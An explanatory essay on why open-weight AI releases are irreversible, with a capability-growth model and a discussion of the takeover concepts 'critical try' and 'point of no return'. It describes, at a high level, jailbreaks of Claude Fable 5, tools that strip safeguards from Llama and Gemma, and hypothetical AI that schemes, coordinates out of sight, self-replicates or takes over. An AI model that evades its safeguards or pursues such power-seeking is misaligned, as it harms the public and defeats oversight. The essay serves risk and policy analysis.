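# Open-Weight Release and the Point of No Return in AI Risk

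## Open weights and the argument about irreversible release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and other people use it through an interface. Researchers and companies have disagreed for years about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their most capable models. Much of the dispute concerns misuse, competition and who holds power over the technology, but one argument is about timing. Nobody can take back published weights, and the people who have them can keep making the model more capable, so the day of publication may be the last day anyone can control a danger that appears only months or years later.

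### Weights, interfaces and source code

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a program adjusts billions of them until the model does its task well, and their final values contain what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or a connection to the developer's servers.

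Most people never handle a model's weights. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude sends a prompt and sees a response, while the model stays on a company's machines. The company can log requests, filter answers, close accounts and replace the model with a newer one overnight. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control all of a customer's interactions with the helper, while others let the customer take it home.

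Hosted fine-tuning is a halfway arrangement in which users retrain a model on their own data but the weights stay with the provider. Thinking Machines, an AI developer that sells such a service and also publishes open-weight models, describes how this differs from releasing the weights in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A provider that hosts the weights can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access, but a developer that has published them can do none of this for the copies other people run.

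"Open source" means something different from "open weights", though many people use the terms interchangeably. For ordinary software, it means that programmers publish the source code. For AI, stricter definitions require the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. These extras help outsiders study or rebuild a model, but nobody needs them to run or retrain one, so the argument applies to any release that includes the weights. Some of the literature uses "open source" more loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any model that a developer makes publicly and freely available, without precise requirements on the licence, so its claims about open-source models are about open-weight models in the terms used here.

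People publish weights for good reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open. Thinking Machines adds that open weights let others inspect and revise a developer's training choices, and that without them expertise may become concentrated in a few laboratories. Seger and colleagues, who want limits, say that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to the time they wrote, but they worried about some highly capable future models.

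### Changing a model after its training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks, and it costs far less than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its old contracts so that new drafts follow the house style. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, it can also remove behaviors that the developer trained into the model on purpose, including refusing harmful requests.

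Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour without changing its weights. A familiar example is a coding assistant, in which a program gives the model a project's files, runs the code the model writes, returns the error messages and prompts it again until the code works. Without the scaffold, the same model would produce one draft and stop.

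Elicitation is any effort to draw out the most a model can do, by prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or using more computation per answer. A student does this on a small scale by telling a chatbot to work through a maths problem step by step, asking it five times and keeping the most common answer. Developers do it on a larger scale. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to study the worst that releasing it might lead to.

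It is often hard to tell whether fine-tuning has added an ability or uncovered one. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that models with 32 billion parameters became substantially better at reasoning after training on very little data with very few adjustable parameters, while smaller models did not benefit from the same training. The researchers suggest that the larger models may already have had part of the ability in latent form.

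The useful quantity for the argument about release is extractable capability, the most that anyone can get from a given set of weights with the methods and computing power available at a given date. The definition includes the date because extractable capability can change even when the weights do not.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Release cannot be undone. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy.
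2. Extractable capability grows after release. New methods of fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, together with cheaper computing power, let people get more from the same weights than anyone could on the day of release.
3. Tests at release cannot bound that growth. Testers can measure what present methods draw out of a model. They have no reliable way to measure what later methods will draw out.
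4. Many developers can release. A careful developer can hold back its own model but not anybody else's, so the least cautious one sets the date.
5. Therefore the point of no return, the date after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe, can come earlier than any dangerous behaviour, and earlier than careful developers would choose.

Let C(t) be the extractable capability of a published model at date t, and let D be the danger threshold, the level of capability at which existing defences no longer prevent a catastrophe of a given kind. On the release date r, testers find that C(r) is below D, by a safety margin of D − C(r). After r, C(t) rises by an amount that nobody can predict at r. If it reaches D at a later date s, nobody can withdraw the model, because the last chance to keep it out of circulation was at r, when every test found it below the threshold.

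The conclusion is only that C can reach D, not that it must, and D can move too. Seger and colleagues expect that some models too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish later, as society grows more resilient and safety mechanisms improve.

The second half of the conclusion depends on premise 4, which concerns the number of developers. If only one developer could build such a model, the growth of capability after release would just give that developer a reason to leave a wide safety margin. But if five developers can build one, and four want to wait two years while the fifth publishes this spring, then such a model is released this spring, and the restraint of the other four changes very little. Writers on AI risk use the term "critical try" for an occasion on which failure would be irrecoverable. If the argument is right, a release can be a critical try even when it looks like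 an ordinary product launch to everyone involved.

### How the argument developed

Seger and colleagues made parts of this argument just after Meta published Llama 2. They observed that open release has no "undo" function if significant harms come to light. Patches don't solve the problem, because a developer cannot make users install them, and a user who wants the harmful behaviour has good reason not to. They asked that risk assessments consider how somebody might fine-tune or otherwise amend a model to make misuse easier. In a footnote, they added that people can fine-tune a released model, adapt it and connect it to other systems, so its true range of behaviours can shift in ways that nobody can test before release, which is close to premises 2 and 3. They also warned that developers may not adopt risk assessments voluntarily, which suggests the fourth premise without quite stating it.

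A fuller version appeared in September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early writing about AI risk. OpenAI had just presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Nesov (2024), in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, noted that open-weight models such as Meta's Llama-3-405B did not seem capable of dangerous thinking, but that o1 suggested further training could get long chains of useful reasoning out of a model at about that level. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, had shown that capabilities can come from computing power alone, without additional data. If developers could train long reasoning in the same way, they would no longer depend on slow and costly human labelling, and many more people could afford the extra training.

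Nesov used the word "overhang" for the gap this leaves in an open-weight model. The weights go out without the reasoning training, so the public forms its view of the model from a weaker version of it. The discussion under the post spells out the sequence for Llama 4, which Meta had yet to publish:

- Meta trains a larger model and outside evaluators test it. They do not apply o1-style training first, because the know-how is not yet public.
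- The model passes, and Meta publishes the weights in good faith.
- A few months later the know-how spreads. People apply it to the published weights, and the model crosses thresholds that would have stopped the release.

On this account, the decision to publish was never an informed one, even with third-party testing. One participant expected that once evaluators include reasoning training in their tests, they will still be missing something else, perhaps useful long-term memory or continuous learning. A more hopeful observation in the thread is that these blind spots get worse as developers scale up the original training but shrink as methods improve, because better methods also let evaluators see more of what a model can do.

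Defenders of the argument now cite Llama-3-405B, which Meta published in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers released s1, a dataset of only about a thousand worked reasoning traces, and fine-tuning on so small a set costs very little. Defenders claim that anyone could now use it to turn the 2024 model into one that reasons at length, which was not possible when the model came out. This made little practical difference, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that is much cheaper to run, was already public. But defenders argue that if a closed frontier model one day shows that it can do AI research by itself, or copy itself and survive without human help, people may then be able to fine-tune and scaffold older open weights to do the same, including weights that passed every test at release. The computing power used to train a model would then be a better guide to the risk of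 publishing it than anything testers can get it to do at the time.

By 2026, parts of the argument had appeared in official and semi-official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the irreversibility of open-weight release among its main points, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same observation with the phrase "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes close to premise 3. It calls for worst-case assessments that cover malicious fine-tuning, but says it is unclear how to make these estimates rigorously. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns the same idea into a design requirement that safeguards in open-weight models survive adversarial fine-tuning.

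The best-known recent statement of the argument is a post by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. He published it on the company's website in late July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He had in mind cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, in which a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. He denied ever having sought a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic sells closed models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions critics who accuse the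 company of talking down open weights to protect its business.

In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a short LessWrong post from November, Mcmurchie (2026) reports that he found old language models very easy to jailbreak, or talk out of their safety training. He expects the same to be true of today's best models within some years. Better safety work on new models does not protect the old ones, and he thinks some capabilities, above all biological ones, will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now. He acknowledges that his list of possible disasters is guesswork. His mechanism differs from Nesov's in that the model does not have to become more capable. People only have to get better at defeating its safeguards.

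### Holding some premises without the others

The premises can be accepted or rejected separately, and several of the people above accept only some of them. Amodei says plainly that release cannot be undone, but he also writes that testing should settle whether open models pose an increased risk, which relies on pre-release tests more than premise 3 would justify. Thinking Machines also calls release irreversible and safety tests an imperfect proxy, but still believes that a developer can reach open release safely by widening access in stages.

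Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone may accept that capability grows after release but think testers can forecast the growth well enough to leave a sufficient margin. Someone else may accept the first three premises but expect governments or the cost of training to keep the number of capable developers small, in which case even the least cautious developer may be cautious enough. A third person may accept all four but expect closed systems to cross the danger threshold first, so that what happens with open weights makes little difference.

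One can accept that release is irreversible and still think it does good on balance. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models broaden defensive capability and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. In the notation above, they expect openness to increase D. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed to him at least as likely. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

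## What "critical try" and "point of no return" mean for a released model

People who make the argument about release borrow the phrases "critical try" and "point of no return" from earlier writing about AI takeover. The writers who introduced them were mostly thinking of a laboratory switching on a very powerful system, so both phrases need some adjustment to apply to weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

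### The first critical try

The phrase "first critical try" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people will kill everyone. One is that developers must get alignment right the first time they operate a system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because an unaligned system at that level would kill everyone before anyone could learn from the failure and try again. One example is a system that can get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. Researchers can still learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no retries, because with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

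The essay also sets a deadline. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if somebody stopped Facebook's AI laboratory, he writes, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. He imagines such a group building its own dangerous AI, but if a leading developer had published its weights, the group could start from those.

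In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that an action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would lead to a critical failure if the assumption were false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and if that is wrong, they will die before they can learn from the mistake. Drinking the water is still reasonable because the assumption is almost certainly true. The danger of a critical try depends on how likely the assumption is to be false and on whether people can check it first in conditions where mistakes do little harm. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex project that people got right the first time because they had learned enough from safer work.

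He also expects developers to defend many near-term systems by claiming that the AI could not do some harmful thing even if it tried. Relying on that claim is a critical try too. A developer that publishes weights relies on a much broader version of the claim, which must hold for every model anyone might make from those weights, using any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, for as long as copies exist. Many open-weight releases have not led to a catastrophe, which is some evidence for the claim, but that evidence is weaker when the next model is more capable than all of them.

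A release can also be completely safe without anyone being able to know it. Carlsmith imagines scientists running an experiment near a supervolcano. They might reasonably see a 10% chance of setting off an eruption, even though nothing they do could cause one. Similarly, uncertainty about later modifications can make releasing a model a gamble, even if the release would have turned out well whatever the developer did.

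### Which kinds of takeover fit many modified copies

Carlsmith ties the usual meaning of "first critical try" to the first time AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four kinds:

- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- Coordination: a set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
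- Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if all the agents in some set sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if they did so over a long period.

People may not know when one of these tries is happening. A takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there may be a series of systems, each a little more likely to succeed than the last, without a clear first critical try.

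Suppose a developer publishes a model and ten thousand people fine-tune it for their own purposes. The concept of a unilateral advantage fits this case poorly, because Carlsmith roughly counts copies as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same consequences in the world, and separate fine-tuning will tend to make their goals differ. But if fine-tuning left some underlying goal intact, the copies would still be one agent by his definition, even if they seemed very different to their users.

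The copies might also coordinate. Carlsmith thinks preventing unmonitored communication between AI systems may be an important line of defence, at least against systems only somewhat more capable than humans. A developer that hosts a model can watch for such communication. Once the weights are public, whoever runs each copy has to do the monitoring, and some of those people won't.

Copies that never communicate can still fail together, because they may share a flaw from their original training. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), lists the diversity of AI systems among the conditions that matter most before a catastrophe. His example of low diversity is a world where all the relevant systems are fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. A war or a natural disaster could then give all of them the same opportunity at once, which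 is Carlsmith's short-term correlation.

Long-term correlation seems to fit released models best, because people modify the copies at different times, in different countries and for different reasons. One copy might start replicating itself on servers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later, without any contact between them. Carlsmith considers this vulnerability more worrying than the short-term one, because a looser correlation would be enough for a catastrophe. He also thinks it is easier to avoid, since people have more time to notice and correct each case. But the developer of a closed model can make that correction partly by shutting down or retraining every copy it hosts after the first incident. Once a model is released, people have to find the copies one at a time, which makes a slow series of failures harder to survive.

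### The point of no return

The point of no return, as Kokotajlo defines it in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), is the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day can come years before any AI takes power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will finish their own versions before anyone can convince them of the danger. In another, weaker AI systems make so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow down. In a third, persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who advises people to focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event itself.

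In *Against GDP*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return slightly differently, as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. He compares it to European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to change the outcome, although world economic output had not yet begun to accelerate. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies. One of his scenarios resembles the argument about open weights. In it, people cause an existential catastrophe, by accident or on purpose, because the tools for doing so have spread.

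Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually, over years. A critic of his essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people can do, just as whether it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo answered that he had defined the date of that point relative to a "we", and for a published model a lot depends on who "we" are. The developer loses control over the model on the day of release, while a government that can restrict computer chips or screen orders for synthetic DNA may keep some influence for years.

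A critical try and a point of no return can therefore fall on different dates, and one can occur without the other. A laboratory that switches on a system able to take over makes a critical try in Yudkowsky's sense, but if the system turns out to be aligned, people keep their influence and no point of no return has passed. A released model, by contrast, may be unable to overthrow anybody on the day of publication, so its release is not a critical try in this narrow sense. If later modifications make it dangerous and nobody has another way to stop it, the release was still the point of no return, because it was the last chance to prevent the catastrophe. It was a critical try only in Carlsmith's broader sense, with respect to the assumption that the model would stay harmless.

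### A simple model of the dates

As before, C(t) is extractable capability and r is the release date. The danger threshold is now a function of time, D(t), because defences can improve or decay. A release looks safe if C(r) < D(r), and danger begins at s, when C(t) first reaches D(t).

Take some invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, and count t in months from release, so that r = 0. Let C(t) = 60 + 2t and let D stay at 100. The safety margin at release is 40 points. It shrinks by 2 points a month, so danger begins in month 20. Now suppose that defences improve and D(t) = 100 + t. The margin shrinks by only 1 point a month, and danger begins in month 40. If C rises by c points a month and D by d, then

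s − r = (D(r) − C(r)) / (c − d)

as long as c is greater than d. If defences improve at least as fast as capability, C never reaches D and the danger never comes. When the two rates are close, small errors in estimating them matter a great deal. If D rose by 1.5 points a month instead of 1, the wait would double again, to 80 months.

Capability may not grow in a straight line. Suppose that in month 6 someone discovers a training method that adds 30 points to C, the capability people can get from the weights. With a fixed threshold, the model becomes dangerous immediately, because C jumps from 72 to 102. With improving defences, it becomes dangerous in month 10 instead of month 40.

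If the model is closed, its developer can intervene at any time before s. It can test the model again in month 15, find that C has reached 90, and then restrict access or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer made its last decision in month 0, when C was 60. That decision required a forecast of both C and D over the model's whole life, whereas the developer of a closed model needs only to take regular measurements and be willing to act on them. It may not be willing, or somebody may steal the weights. Withdrawing one model also does not stop another developer from building an equivalent one.

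### Misuse and takeover

The model doesn't specify who causes the harm. In misuse, people who already want to hurt others use the AI as a tool. The AI only has to give them enough help, and its own goals hardly matter. In a takeover, the AI itself disempowers people, so it has to be far more capable and have goals that lead it to seek power. Those goals can come from its original training or from someone's later changes.

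Criminal misuse would also give more warning than an AI takeover. Astral Codex Ten argues that before AI makes bioterrorism a thousand times as effective, it will make it twice as effective, which might look like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. The government would then panic and ban everything. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would try to alert nobody until it was sure of winning, so waiting for a first incident would be foolish. In the model's terms, criminals reveal how high C is while it is still below D, but a scheming AI hides it.

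This is a good reason to treat the two dangers separately, but it helps less with weights that are already public. A ban after the first attacks would stop new releases but leave the old copies available. If people can keep making those copies more capable, the warning from those attacks is mainly useful for improving defences in time. Astral Codex Ten also concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between a small increase in danger and a huge one.

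The same release can raise one risk and lower the other. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19. The estimate is very rough. The essay attributes 30 million deaths to Covid-19, and a 0.1% chance of that many deaths comes to only 30,000, so the 100,000 estimate implies a probability nearer 0.3% or some deadlier pandemics.

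Even so, the author thinks the benefits probably outweigh this drawback. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects open weights to reduce it by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, publishing the most capable weights improves safety less than the essay assumes. The author expects open release to do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

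*We have no plan for preventing loss of control* (2025) observes that nearly all research on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who takes at least basic precautions. Someone who modifies an open-weight model at home may take none. A safety researcher replied in the comments that the world is still better off if the more powerful developers have aligned or controlled their own models, because those models can help defend against the misaligned ones. On that view, the takeover threshold D depends largely on how strong the well-behaved AI systems are, and it could rise quickly.

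### What people can still do after a release

A release is not a point of no return if other ways of preventing the catastrophe remain. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends one such way, reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. This approach treats C and the number of copies as fixed and tries to change D, so it does not require anyone to recall copies of the model.

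Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* turns this idea into a strong objection. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing a given level of capability falls fast. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well. Toner proposes using the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can already see what attackers will soon be able to do. She favours delaying open releases somewhat to lengthen it. If she is right, the dangerous capability will reach the public anyway, and any particular release mostly affects when.

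Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the time, L, that defences take to build. Defenders have to start by s − L, so the last date on which anyone can prevent the catastrophe is r or s − L, whichever is later. In the example with a fixed threshold, danger begins in month 20. If an adequate defence takes 6 months to build, people can wait until month 14, and the release was not the point of no return. If it takes 24 months, they would have had to start 4 months before the release, so the decision to publish was the last chance to prevent the catastrophe. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that biological defence is slow, which implies a large L, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as an example.

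Defenders also need to know roughly when s will be. Toner's buffer lets them know this as long as the best closed models acquire a capability well before the open ones do. She concedes that new techniques might suddenly make already published models much more capable hackers. If no one foresaw the 30-point jump in month 6, even a defence that took only 6 months would have had to begin on the day of release. Toner also says that her argument does not cover takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

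Openness might speed up the defences. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter from July, points to open-source software, which developers around the world could study and improve and which now supports most of the internet. If open weights work the same way, a release could turn a fixed threshold into one that rises by a point a month. In the example, that would postpone the danger from month 20 to month 40. A developer that kept the weights would forgo this benefit, but it could still withdraw its model in month 19.

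Limiting computing power is another way to act after release. A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* notes that open weights give weaker groups a model but not the computers to run it on a large scale. That could be a major obstacle to a takeover that needs many copies running at once, but it is much less of an obstacle to a terrorist who wants clear instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors, since that takes very little computing.

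The comparison with nuclear weapons shows why such limits may not last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nuclear non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She thinks export controls can plausibly limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but can't stop someone from stacking eight of them in a basement. The protection these controls give against a published model therefore depends on how many chips the catastrophe would take, and that number falls as people learn to get more out of each chip.

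## What a developer can no longer undo after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can still do after launching a closed model that it hosts: monitor use, limit how many requests someone sends, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also treats downloadable weights as the dividing line. Openness has many degrees, but the developer's position changes most sharply when anyone can download the weights.

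| Power | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The host sees every request and can keep records. | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines. |
| Blocking a user | The host can close an account or cap its requests. | Only a company that hosts a copy can do this, and only to its own customers. |
| Changing safeguards | The host changes them for everyone at once. | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. |
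| Withdrawing the model | The host switches it off. | The developer can take down its download page, but existing copies still work. |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners. After the release, researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and that the company had to disable both models for all its customers. The shutdown also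 cut off people who used Fable 5 through other companies, as Vercel told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after being unavailable for about 18 days. During that time Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic applied the new safeguard to every user at once, including any who would have refused it, which the developer of an open-weight model has no way to do.

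The episode is good evidence that a host can withdraw and repair a model, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevented any harm. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models. Anthropic was disputing the order, so it had an interest in making this claim. But if the claim is true, the suspension removed a popular product while the same ability remained available in other models.

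A host's control is also cruder than the list of powers suggests. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Monitoring has drawbacks too. Anthropic had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it says the policy harms its relations with customers. Supporters of open weights could reasonably cite the episode in their favour, because someone who runs their own copy of a model can't suddenly lose it to a government order.

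### Altered copies

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* tested how well safeguards hold up once people have a model's weights. Its journalists used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the report. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests with Alice, an AI safety group, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

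The tool's maker, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since he released it the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The report doesn't mention any independent check of his figures. The download count is a poor measure of users, because one person can download the same file many times, and many users probably want a model without refusals for harmless reasons. Still, even a tenth of that number would be far more copies than a developer could trace.

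The tests show that the refusals disappear, but not that the answers would help anyone carry out an attack, since a model that is willing to answer can still be wrong. When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should judge it as if it had no refusals, because some users will have it in that form within hours. Toh and Jain cite earlier researchers who had already undone the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They also cite a team that removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private doesn't rule out this kind of attack, though the provider of a closed model can detect it and cut off the customer.

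### Recall, repair and limits on use

"Irreversible" can mean that nobody can recall the weights, that nobody can restore the safeguards, or that nobody can limit what people do with the model. These claims are not equally strong.

In practice, a developer cannot recall released weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, can remove weights, but people who already have them can share them in other ways. The French developer Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

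A developer cannot restore safeguards on other people's copies without their help, as Seger and colleagues pointed out about patches. Many businesses would presumably install a corrected version to avoid embarrassment, so releasing one can still prevent many accidents.

Limiting use is partly possible. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told NTIA that even material posted publicly is obscure by default, and that its spread depends largely on platforms. If the main sites removed altered models, people with little technical skill would find them harder to get. But platforms don't always want to do this. GitHub told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because of its educational value. Licences can forbid harmful uses, though NTIA notes they can be hard to enforce.

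Cloud companies can also refuse to run a model or close a customer's account. NTIA points out that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which makes them easier to restrict through legal pressure. But companies' policies differ. Featherless, which sells access to open-weight models, advertises that it keeps no logs of prompts or answers. The model's developer can't overrule a company that chooses not to monitor its customers.

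### Hardware as a brake

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. It is probably the best example of a model that anyone can download but few can run. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The model has 896 specialised blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token (a small piece of text). Featherless explains that this saves computation but not memory, because the next token might need any of the 896. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes.

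vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. With Nvidia's B200, it takes at least 16. Moonshot's own advice, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), is to use 64 or more. Featherless estimates that suitable hardware costs about $740,000 to buy. It also says that no consumer graphics card will do, since the smallest compressed version takes 466 gigabytes and the largest consumer cards hold 32. Featherless profits when people give up on buying hardware, but the memory figures don't depend on its opinion.

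Renting is much cheaper. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack describes running the model the day after its release on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, at $64 an hour. Downloading the files took about half an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the company started the software. At that rate, a month would cost about $46,000, but six hours would cost $384. Someone willing to use another company's copy can pay Featherless $50 a month for limited use. These prices would deter someone who wants to run thousands of copies around the clock, but not someone who needs a few long conversations.

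Retraining K3 is harder than running it. The *Financial Times* test is weak evidence of how hard, because Llama 3.3 is about a fortieth of K3's size. But the software is no longer much of an obstacle. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced public tools on the day of release for running the model and for training it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Only one group has to pay for the retraining, because if it publishes the altered weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run them.

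Falling costs weaken this constraint. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of better hardware, better algorithms and market forces. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 can run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It adds that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

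Both findings concern a level of performance, which people can often reach with newer and smaller models. They don't mean that K3 itself will soon fit on a gaming card. K3 still needs a lot of memory, and the chips have recently become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose from late 2025, although the industry had expected them to drop considerably as newer chips arrived. Contract prices for some kinds of memory rose to four or five times their level a year earlier. Another SemiAnalysis article puts one-year H100 rental contracts 40% above their low of October 2025. It also reports that the newest chips can produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation did a year ago, so each answer may still get cheaper for those who can afford the machines.

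Hardware will probably keep limiting who can run K3 for some years, but it will limit access to abilities like K3's for less time. If a much smaller model of equal ability appears in 2028, anyone with a good graphics card may be able to use it. The smaller model's release would then be the one that mattered, unless its makers had built it from K3's weights or trained it on K3's answers.

### Old models and stolen weights

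Most people stop using a model when a better one comes out. This makes old releases less dangerous, because fewer copies are running and criminals would rather use the newest model. This reduction in danger lasts only while someone keeps publishing better models. If governments banned new releases, people would have a good reason to go back to the last models published before the ban. By contrast, a host that retires a closed model ends its use for everyone, whether or not a replacement exists.

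Theft is a better objection, because the developer of a closed model can lose control of it too. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. By early March the weights had leaked online, and Meta could no more recall them than if it had published them openly. NTIA cites the leak in its discussion of how people remove safeguards from models and then share those models.

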